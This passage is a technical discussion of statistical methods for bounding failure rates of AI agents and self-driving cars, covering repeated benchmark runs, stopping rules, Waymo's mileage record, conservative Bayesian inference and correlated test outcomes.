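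The main test used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. Four models answered them: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater ran each prompt at temperature 0, first three times, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 times, which gave 9,000 answers per model. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, labelled every answer. Harmful advice, gibberish and any answer that did not clearly refuse a harmful request counted as failures.

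In the three-run test, Gemma and GPT-OSS had almost equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In the 100-run test, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. The kinds of failure also differed:

| Share of answers | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No clear refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 6.1% |

Depending on which of these count as failures, Gemma fails between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS.

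Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides such differences, but the number of runs cannot fully explain this one, so some other difference between the two tests must have contributed. The average of three runs should be the same as the average of 100, only less precise. The scoring scale gave half a point for an answer with no clear refusal. Scored this way, the labels from the 100-run test give about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the scores from the three-run test.

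The choice of prompts affected Gemma's failure rate much more than temperature did. In an earlier calibration on separate safety prompts, Gemma failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at the maximum temperature of 1.0. Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by a number of queries, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. That forecast applies only to a service whose users send requests like the 90 prompts.

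The study treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed failure probability, as the exact binomial bound does, but it computes its error bars with a bootstrap that resamples the prompts. Resampling prompts is sensible because the margin of error on Gemma's failure rate would be about ±0.8 percentage points if all 9,000 runs were independent, but about ±8 points if each prompt either always failed or never failed.

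The exact bound is still useful for a single prompt. If a model answers a prompt safely 100 times out of 100, its failure probability on that prompt is below 3% with 95% confidence. With 90 such bounds, an assessor should expect up to four or five to be wrong. Each bound has to rise to 7.2% to give 95% confidence that all 90 hold at once.

### Stopping early and rerunning until a pass

A confidence bound depends on how the testers decide when to stop. If the budget runs out after 400 tests without a failure, the assessor can use the formula with n = 400 and report a bound of 0.75%. The guarantee holds because the results did not influence the decision to stop.

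The confidence bound is not valid if the testers stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose the owner requires a 95% upper bound of at most 0.5% on the failure probability p. This takes 598 tests with no failures, 947 with one failure or 1,258 with two. A tester who starts with the first plan and moves on to the next whenever the agent has failed too often gives the agent three chances to pass. An agent with a p of exactly 0.5% passes at the first check with probability 5.0%, at the second with a further 2.6% and at the third with another 1.8%, so the total chance of a wrong pass is 9.4%. If the tester is willing to continue indefinitely, this agent is certain to pass eventually.

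Rerunning the whole test after a failure is worse. An agent with a p of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. If its developer repeats the test until a campaign is clean and reports only that one, the chance of a clean report is 40% within ten campaigns and more than half within 14. The owner cannot detect this from the report, so they need a complete log in which every campaign counts. A developer who repairs the agent between campaigns has a new version to test and can legitimately start again from zero, but each new version has another chance to pass by luck.

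Testers who want to check results before testing ends can divide the 5% chance of a wrong pass among the checks in advance. With three checks at 1.67% each, passing the first requires 817 tests without a failure instead of 598, and the total chance of a wrong pass stays below 5%.

Broadwater suggests sampling each prompt only until the estimate settles, which took about 20 to 50 runs in the study. This rule works poorly for rare failures, because the estimated failure rate stays at zero until the model first fails, so testing stops earliest where failures are hardest to find. The failure probability could still be 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure.

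The testers' plan for when to stop affects the bound even when the data are identical. Suppose the agent's only failure occurs on the 1,000th task. If the testers had always intended to run 1,000 tasks, the bound is 0.47%. If they had intended to stop at the first failure, the bound is 0.30%, because it then depends on the chance of getting at least 999 successes first. Many statisticians find it odd that an intention should matter. A Bayesian posterior is the same in both cases, since the probability of the data is proportional to p(1 − p)^999 under either plan.

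### Driverless miles and road deaths

The best-known use of the clean-record bound is in a 2016 report by RAND, an American research institute, on whether test driving can show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer if each mile counts as a task, since 3/p is 275 million when p is 1.09 in 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

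The blog Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The blog's figures are 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so the correction would raise the required mileage by about 9%, to 300 million miles.

RAND also calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this figure and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. The paper instead proposes a criterion for zero to ten fatal crashes. Its criticism does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial model.

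A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has almost exactly the mileage in RAND's calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total through March was about 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter and probably passed 275 million in early July.

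The record is not free of deaths, however. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period and outside the cities that Waymo's figures cover. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths in its summary, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes on their own. The true number for the 271.3 million miles is therefore at least one. The exact method gives these bounds:

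| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

With one fatal crash, the data do not show at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars match RAND's human rate, nor do they show that the cars are worse. Human drivers at that rate would cause about three deaths on average over the same distance, and one or none about 21% of the time. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 435 million miles in the spring of 2027, which would be enough to show a match only if there were no further deaths in those cities.

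RAND's rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, so a comparison with it should include the motorcyclist's death, even though he hit the Waymo. An assessor who counts only the deaths that the car caused has to apply the same rule to human drivers, which lowers the rate to beat and raises the mileage needed. RAND's rate also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

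The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Three crashes give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 per million miles, about one-seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Waymo computes its intervals with exact methods, including Clopper–Pearson. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

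Most other companies do not have to disclose their driverless mileage, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, so nobody can repeat the calculation for them. In February 2026, the Chinese service Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI.

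All these bounds treat Waymo's cars as one unchanging system with the same chance of a fatal crash on every mile, although the company updates its software and moves into new cities. They also ignore what engineers knew about the cars before the first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineering mailing-list post by a co-author of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, defends the simple calculation as a best-case check, because a claim that fails even when all the miles count in full is certainly too optimistic. For a more realistic assessment, the post recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, which conservative Bayesian inference is meant to answer.

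## Conservative Bayesian inference from partial beliefs

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have reviewed its design or seen how similar systems behaved. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it requires a full prior, and few assessors can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a limited statement about p, and gives the least favourable result that any prior consistent with that statement can produce.

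### What a clean record leaves to the prior

Assessors who do not want to commit to a particular belief often use a default prior, such as the uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior. With the uniform prior, the agent in the running example had a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks without a dangerous failure. The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), so it puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With this prior and the same evidence, the agent's chance is 71%.

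If the agent had failed 100 of the 1,000 tests, the choice of prior would hardly matter. The mean of p would be 10.08% under the uniform prior and 10.04% under the Jeffreys prior. A record with no failures has much less influence because it does little to distinguish between small values of p. An agent has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests if p is 0.0001 and a 99.9% chance if p is one in a million. The relative probabilities of these two values are therefore almost the same after the tests as they were in the prior.

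The two default priors differ most at such small values. Under the uniform prior, the probability that p is at most 0.0001 is 0.01%, and under the Jeffreys prior it is 0.64%. An engineer who has studied the agent might say 10% or 90%. Zhao and colleagues argue that assessors who have to supply a complete distribution often pick a plausible or mathematically convenient curve, and so add assumptions they have no evidence for. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

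### From a partial belief to a worst case

A CBI assessment has four steps:

1. The assessor states a partial prior belief that evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001".
2. The assessor chooses one question, such as how probable it is, given the tests, that p is at most 0.001.
3. Bayes' rule updates every prior that fits the stated belief. There are infinitely many of these.
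4. The assessor reports the least favourable of the resulting answers.

For each kind of question, a theorem identifies the worst prior, so the assessor doesn't have to search through all of them. The reported answer is then conservative for any full prior consistent with the stated belief. It depends on the same assumptions about the tests and the oracle as the bounds from counts alone.

### The nuclear origin of the method

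CBI began with *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which examines an argument from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 0.0001. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system alongside the software could support a stronger reliability claim. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that engineers could treat the weaker claim of 0.001 as certain because confidence in 0.0001 was fairly high.

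Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is valid. Suppose that an assessor has a doubt of x that p is at most y, and so a confidence of 1 − x. The least favourable prior places the confidence at the top of its permitted range, at p = y, and all the doubt at p = 1, a system that always fails. The mean of p, which is also the probability of failure on the next task, is then

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

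An assessor who is 99% sure that p is at most 0.001 has an x of 0.01 and a y of 0.001. The worst-case mean is 0.011, eleven times the claimed limit, and the 1% doubt accounts for 0.01 of it. Lowering y to one in a million would reduce the mean only to 0.010. An assessor who claims that p is at most 0.0001 would have to be 99.91% sure of it to justify a mean of 0.001. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the result was too conservative to be useful when based on prior beliefs alone.

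Tests change this quickly, since a single success proves that the system does not always fail. After n clean tests, the worst prior still has two points, but the doubt moves from p = 1 to a smaller value, z. The mean of p becomes

[(1 − x) · y · (1 − y)^n + x · z · (1 − z)^n] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n]

The worst z is the one that makes this expression largest. It lies between values close to y, which are plausible but pose little danger, and very high values, which would be dangerous but are hard to believe given the clean record.

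Suppose the agent's assessor is 90% sure before the tests that p is at most 0.0001. The worst-case mean is then 10%. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst z is 0.00114 and the worst-case mean is 0.014%, about 700 times lower. Fewer tests can also lower the worst-case mean a great deal. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% sure that p is at most 0.0005, and 50 clean tests reduce the worst-case mean from 1.05% to 0.057%.

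### The worst prior for a confidence claim

Regulators and owners often want a confidence statement instead of a mean. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of CBI for self-driving cars, and the longer 2020 paper contains the theorem and its proof. The assessor starts with confidence θ that p is at most an engineering target ε, and after the tests wants to know how confident to be that p is at most some weaker bound b.

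For any prior, this confidence equals G/(G + B). G is the sum, over all values of p that satisfy the bound, of the prior probability of each value times the chance that a system with that value would produce the observed record. B is the same sum over the values above the bound. The worst prior makes G as small and B as large as possible.

With a clean record, the chance (1 − p)^n falls as p rises. The belief in the target therefore does least for the claim if it all sits at the upper end of its range, at p = ε. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie between ε and b, where it would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it above b. It does most harm just above b, because a system there is the likeliest of the unacceptable ones to pass all the tests. This leaves two points and the guarantee

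confidence that p ≤ b is at least θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

In the running example, θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0001, b is 0.001 and n is 1,000. An agent at the target passes all the tests with probability 0.905, and an agent just above the bound does so with probability 0.368. G is 0.9 × 0.905, or 0.814, and B is 0.1 × 0.368, or 0.037. The assessor can therefore be at least 95.7% confident that p is at most 0.001.

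If the assessor had started with only 10% belief in the target, the same tests would guarantee only 21% confidence in it. The test counts alone give 63% for the same bound, but that is a frequentist confidence level, defined over repeated test campaigns, rather than a degree of belief.

The formula can also be solved for the number of clean tests needed to reach a confidence of c:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − b)]

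To reach 95% confidence that the agent's p is at most 0.001, the assessor needs 830 clean tests if the starting belief in that target is 90%, and 5,710 if it is 10%. The method based on counts requires 2,995. If the starting belief is already 95% or more, the formula requires no tests.

### Mileage for self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to RAND's question about driverless cars. They imagined a company that aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the company has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is 10% sure, the same confidence takes 476 million miles. The formula matches RAND's figure of 275 million miles when the starting belief is about 49%.

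The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the starting belief, which is demanding. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would have one fatality in about 9.2 billion miles, so road tests cannot establish the belief in advance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could come from a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a system can be simple and may not need machine learning, so engineers can check it with conventional methods. They could also look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults.

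Neither starting belief allows a claim better than the target. For claims close to the target, CBI can require more clean tests than the counts alone. With 90% belief that the agent's p is at most 0.0001, a claim of at most 0.0002 takes about 7,500 clean tests, half of what the counts require. A claim of at most 0.00011 takes about 74,700, nearly three times what the counts require. The guaranteed confidence in the target itself stays at 90% however many clean tests the agent passes, and it is zero for any smaller bound, because the worst prior consistent with the assessor's statement puts the whole 90% exactly at 0.0001.

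Bishop and colleagues found the same limit and thought that most experts would reject it, since a long enough clean record should make any small value of p believable. One solution is to state a second belief about a still smaller p, but people estimate such extreme probabilities poorly. The other is to give some probability to the system having no faults at all. An assessor who is 99% sure that p is at most 0.0005 has a worst-case mean of 0.000504 after 1,000 clean tests. If that 99% includes a 50% probability that the system has no faults, the mean falls to 0.000189, and if it includes a 90% probability, the mean falls to 0.000032. Bishop and colleagues consider such a belief plausible for a simple program with some formal proof of correctness. The same belief would be hard to defend for a language model, though perhaps not for a short piece of ordinary code that blocks the agent from deleting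 files.

### The cost of one failure

While the system has no recorded failures, the worst-case prior places the favourable belief at the top of its range. A single failure usually moves it to the bottom, because an almost perfect system would almost never have failed, so the failure counts most heavily against the belief that the system is that good. The assessor must then also state a lower limit on p. Without one, the favourable belief could sit at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and the guaranteed confidence would stay at zero regardless of later test results.

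Zhao and colleagues set the lower limit for cars at 10^−15 per mile because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles, which is just enough under the strong belief, and then has a fatal crash. By their formula, it needs about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to restore the same claim. With the counts alone, one death adds only 160 million miles. The extra mileage depends heavily on the lower limit. If the limit were 10^−12, the car would need about 850 million more miles instead of 1.5 billion.

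A table by Zhao and colleagues makes the penalty look larger than it is. It lists the miles needed after one fatality to show a rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles:

| Method | Miles needed after one fatality |
|---|---|
| "Classical" entry | 243 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion |
| CBI with 90% belief | 3.88 billion |

The classical entry is 1 divided by 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, which is the average distance per fatality for a car with exactly that rate, not a 95% confidence bound. The exact binomial bound requires 1.15 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior. CBI therefore requires about 3.4 times as much driving as the classical method, rather than the 16 times obtained by comparing it with the classical entry.

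A fleet with one fatality, the fewest that Waymo can have had, would need nearly 1.56 billion miles in total to show that it matches human drivers, given the 90% belief and the lower limit of 10^−15. But these assumptions do not suit a count that includes deaths regardless of fault. If other drivers can cause a fatal crash by running into a Waymo, no software can bring the rate close to 10^−15, and a target 100 times better than human drivers may also be impossible to meet.

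The same would happen to the agent in the running example. If it had failed one of its 1,000 tests, and the assessor was sure only that p is at least one in a million, the guaranteed confidence that p is at most 0.001 would drop from 95.7% to 2.4%. With a lower limit of one in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence would be 19%.

### No prior is worst for every question

The worst prior depends on the question as well as on the tests. Before any tests, the worst prior for the mean of p puts the doubt at p = 1. This same prior becomes very optimistic after a single success, because the success rules out p = 1 and moves all the probability to p = 0.0001. The assessor is then certain that the agent has met its target.

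The same mistake can be subtler. Suppose the agent has passed only 100 tests, and the assessor again started with 90% belief in 0.0001. For the mean of p, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% at about 0.0104. For confidence that p is at most 0.001, the worst prior puts it just above 0.001. An assessor who uses the first prior to calculate the confidence gets 96%, but only 91% is guaranteed. An assessor who uses the second prior to calculate the mean gets 0.00018, but the worst case is 0.00049. Zhao and colleagues show that such errors are always optimistic. This is because no other prior can give a worse answer to a question than the worst prior for that question.

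Bishop and colleagues similarly warned that it would be incorrect to forecast t successes by raising one minus the worst-case mean to the power t. This shortcut is nevertheless safe for a single system by Strigini and Wright's later inequality, because the worst-case mean is at least as large as the mean under any permitted prior. For the agent after 1,000 clean tests, the shortcut gives an 87% chance that the next 1,000 tasks pass without a dangerous failure, which is a cautious figure but not the exact worst case.

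### Predicting the next 1,000 tasks

Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* gives the exact worst case for future successes. Earlier CBI papers had solved individual cases, each with its own method. Their theorem allows any number of past successes and failures, and the assessor can divide the range of p into as many intervals as the evidence supports and give each a probability. The worst prior puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of the interval's ends.

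With one stated belief and a clean record of n tests, the guaranteed chance of t further successes is the smallest value, over all z above ε, of

[θ(1 − ε)^(n + t) + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^(n + t)] / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^n]

The numerator is the probability of passing both the tests and the future tasks, and the denominator is the probability of passing the tests. For the agent with 90% starting belief, the worst z is 0.00082 and the result is 88%. Using the confidence bound instead would give a much weaker guarantee. A confidence of 95.7% that p is at most 0.001 guarantees only a 35% chance of 1,000 further successes, which is 0.957 multiplied by the 37% chance of those successes when p is exactly 0.001.

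The starting belief has a strong effect on all three answers:

| Belief before the tests that p ≤ 0.0001 | Confidence after 1,000 clean tests that p ≤ 0.001 | Worst-case mean of p | Guaranteed chance of 1,000 further successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 0.0012 | 43% |
| 50% | 71% | 0.00038 | 75% |
| 90% | 95.7% | 0.00014 | 88% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.00010 | 90% |

The last column cannot rise above 90.5%, which is the chance that an agent exactly at the target completes 1,000 tasks. With 10% belief, the guarantee is 43%, below the uniform prior's forecast of 50%. With 90% belief, the guarantee is well above the forecasts from both default priors, even though only the guarantee is a worst case. The default priors put so little probability on very small values of p that their forecasts can be more pessimistic than those of a cautious engineer with good evidence.

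### Artificial priors and excessive caution

Nobody believes in the worst-case priors, which is an obvious objection to using them. An engineer who is 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001 does not think that p is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001. The answer in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* is that the stated belief represents the assessor's opinion, while the two-point prior is only the most critical reading of it. If the assessor adds more detail, the worst case moves towards the ordinary Bayesian answer. For example, if the engineer is also 95% sure before the tests that p is at most 0.001, only half of the 10% doubt can lie above that bound, and the guaranteed confidence rises from 95.7% to 97.8%.

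The reply is valid for the guarantee, which is not a best estimate. Robust Bayesian analysis, a branch of statistics related to CBI, calculates both the least and the most favourable answers over a set of priors. A wide gap between them is a sign that the conclusion depends on beliefs the assessor has not stated. For the agent with 90% starting belief, the chance of 1,000 further successes lies between 88% and 100%, and with 10% belief it lies between 43% and 100%. The upper end comes from a prior that allows only a perfect agent or one that always fails, and the first success rules out the second. CBI reports only the lower end, which is reasonable when accepting a bad system is much worse than rejecting a good one. The section on tests that differ from real use describes how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply a related method, with ranges of priors, to language models.

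Caution also requires more tests. Salako and Muhammad compared CBI with a full uniform prior on a requirement of about 99% probability that the next 46 tasks succeed. With the uniform prior, meeting the requirement takes 4,602 failure-free tests. For CBI, they kept only three facts from that prior: its probabilities for p below one in a million, between that and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. CBI requires 46,861 failure-free tests, about ten times as many. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The factor of ten measures how much of the original conclusion came from the smooth shape of the uniform prior. An assessor with evidence for that shape should use it to reduce testing, but choosing the curve for convenience does not justify the reduction.

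If the assessor has stated only that p is probably at most some target, any failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. The stated belief allows a prior that puts all the probability of meeting the target at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and the rest arbitrarily close to p = 1. This result looks absurd to most people when a system has passed 999 of 1,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad call that reaction misguided, because CBI can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. In their view, an assessor who finds the result unbelievable needs evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect, and should include it in the starting belief. This is a fair answer if such evidence exists, but it also means that one-belief CBI is of little practical use after a failure. The assessor should therefore decide on the lower limit on p before the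 tests rather than adjust it after a failure.

### Evidence for the starting belief

Justifying the 90% is a harder problem. CBI protects against careless details in the rest of the prior, but it does not check the stated belief itself. In the running example, if the engineer states 90% when the evidence supports 50%, the guaranteed confidence is 95.7% instead of 71%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments were badly wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind safety claims as "so often wrong". In an example from the 2024 paper, a regulator is 99% sure that the probability of an accident per flight is at most one in a billion, and certain that it is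 at most one in 1,000. The worst-case probability of an accident on the next flight is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion claim. Tightening that claim would barely change this early risk, but reducing either the 1% doubt or the one-in-1,000 limit would lower it proportionally.

The same paper recommends that companies and regulators collect data on how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. For AI agents, this would require a record of earlier agents that passed the same review. Suppose that a firm has reviewed 20 agents and that 18 of them later proved to have a p of at most 0.0001. The observed share is 90%, but the sample is so small that the 95% lower confidence bound is only 72%. After 1,000 clean tests, a cautious assessor who starts with 72% can be at least 86% confident that p is at most 0.001, compared with 95.7% for one who starts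 with 90%. Both figures assume that the new agent resembles the old ones. Building the record would also take a lot of testing, because showing from counts alone that a single agent has a p of at most 0.0001 takes nearly 30,000 clean tasks at 95% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues have extended CBI to pairs of versions or environments. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies CBI to cars that move from one season to another. In both cases, earlier operation can supply part of the evidence. The section on earlier versions covers these methods.

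### What the worst prior does not cover

CBI uses the worst-case prior but takes the test data and the statistical model as given. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that list failures but not their type. In their example, a monitor in a self-driving car decides whether to allow a manoeuvre or to intervene. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. A detailed log of 50,000 decisions might show two failures of each type, while a coarse log would show only a total of four. They found that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. They extended CBI to include the assessor's uncertainty about which types of failure occurred, but the extension still assumes that someone has judged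 every decision correctly.

This matters if the agent's log records only "task failed". An unnecessary call to a human and a deleted database would then produce the same entry, so an assessor could not tell how many of the failures were dangerous.

All the calculations in this section also assume that test outcomes are independent for a fixed p. Salako and Zhao dropped this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and related work, and found that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the conservative result.

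## When test results depend on one another

Every bound so far assumes that test outcomes are independent for a fixed p, meaning that the result of one test does not change the chance that another test fails. Two independent tests both fail with probability p², which is one in a million if p is 0.001. If the second test always has the same result as the first, both fail with probability 0.001, and the second test adds no information.

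### Where dependence comes from

Engineers knew of the problem long before language models. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives several causes. Successive inputs can linger among those that trigger a fault, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and conditions can worsen over time, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. Tests of AI systems add more:

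- Several runs of one task share its difficulty.
- Variants of one template share its structure, so an agent that misreads a refund rule may misread it in every variant.
- Memory carries an early mistake in a conversation into later tasks.
- Shared tools fail together. An outage of a payment service can spoil a whole afternoon of tests.
- A single judge model brings the same blind spots to every run it scores.

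The bounds remain valid when a sample contains similar tasks, as long as testers draw each one separately. If 5% of real tasks are refund requests, a random sample of 1,000 tasks contains about 50 of them. The bounds are no longer reliable if testers draw one refund request and use it, or close copies of it, 50 times.

### Effective sample size

Suppose the 1,000 clean runs in the running example were 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. Their effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate.

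Let M be the number of tasks and m the number of runs of each, so that n = M · m. Each outcome has variance v = p(1 − p). Two runs of the same task have correlation ρ, and therefore covariance ρv, while runs of different tasks have none. The number of failures among the m runs of one task then has variance

m · v + m(m − 1) · ρ · v = m · v · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the M tasks and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate, (v/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With independent runs it would be v/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

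n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 95 independent ones. The 95% upper bound on p rises from 0.3% to about 3.1%. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help, because the effective sample size n_eff can never exceed M/ρ, which is 100 here.

The correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains. ρ is high when an agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured ρ at 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. At 0.59, an unlimited number of runs of one task gives only as much information as 1.7 independent runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs at temperature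 0. The answers hardly vary between runs, so counting the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Rewording a question may add as little information as repeating it. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each rule has about 45 question variants. The correlation within a rule averages 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130 questions. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

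Low correlations also matter when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. Testing 1,000 such prompts without a failure would give an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate.

Having the same model rate an item again is a weak check. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

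### Why the formula is only a guide after a clean record

A record without failures contains no information about how failures cluster, because every outcome is the same and there is no variance to divide between and within tasks. The assessor has to get ρ from another source, perhaps the agent's ordinary failures, but dangerous failures may cluster differently.

Even a known ρ does not settle the bound. The formula matches the variance of the failure rate, whereas the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures at all, and patterns of failure with the same ρ can differ widely in that probability. For 50 tasks run 20 times each, with ρ = 0.5, the exact bounds are:

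| How failures are spread over tasks | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| A few tasks always fail, and the others all fail equally rarely | 0.57% |
| Failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common smooth curve | 1.7% |
| A few tasks fail about half the time, and the others never fail | 3.0% |

The top and bottom rows show the two extremes of this correlation. In the top row, half of p comes from rare failures that could occur on any task, and 1,000 runs would probably have revealed them. In the bottom row, the test misses the problem unless one of the few bad tasks is among the 50. The rough figure of 3.1% is therefore close to the worst case here.

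*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls using n_eff in a binomial calculation a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model, which produces the middle row. That model is more principled, but it assumes a particular curve. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. An assessor who cannot justify a lower value of ρ can assume ρ = 1, which counts only the 50 tasks and gives the 5.8% bound from the section on test counts.

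### Attempts, tasks and scenarios

Some evaluators of agents now resample whole tasks instead of single runs. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) built 328 safety cases from 76 workplace tasks and ran 20 combinations of model and agent software on every case. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe. To calculate the margins of error, they drew 76 tasks at random with replacement, included every run from each drawn task, and repeated this 5,000 times. The margin on the 68.0% would be about 1.1 percentage points if all the runs were independent, and roughly 10 points if all runs from the same task had the same outcome. Resampling estimates from the data where the margin lies between these extremes. It cannot give a useful margin when no run is unsafe, because every resample will also contain no unsafe runs.

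Milletarì and Kundu add a third level above attempts and tasks. A scenario, in their terms, is a business setting with its own tools and starting conditions, such as retail or banking support. They compared a language model, Qwen-3.8-27B, before and after further training on 507 tasks in five scenarios:

| Scenario | Success before | Success after | Gain in points | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
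| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 | 1.2 |

The average gain is 9.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points for these five scenarios. If the five are a sample from the many settings where the model might work, the standard error rises to about 1.7 points because the gains differ so much between scenarios. A buyer in a sixth industry needs the larger figure. The average also combines gains and losses. In banking support, 69 tasks improved and 28 got worse.

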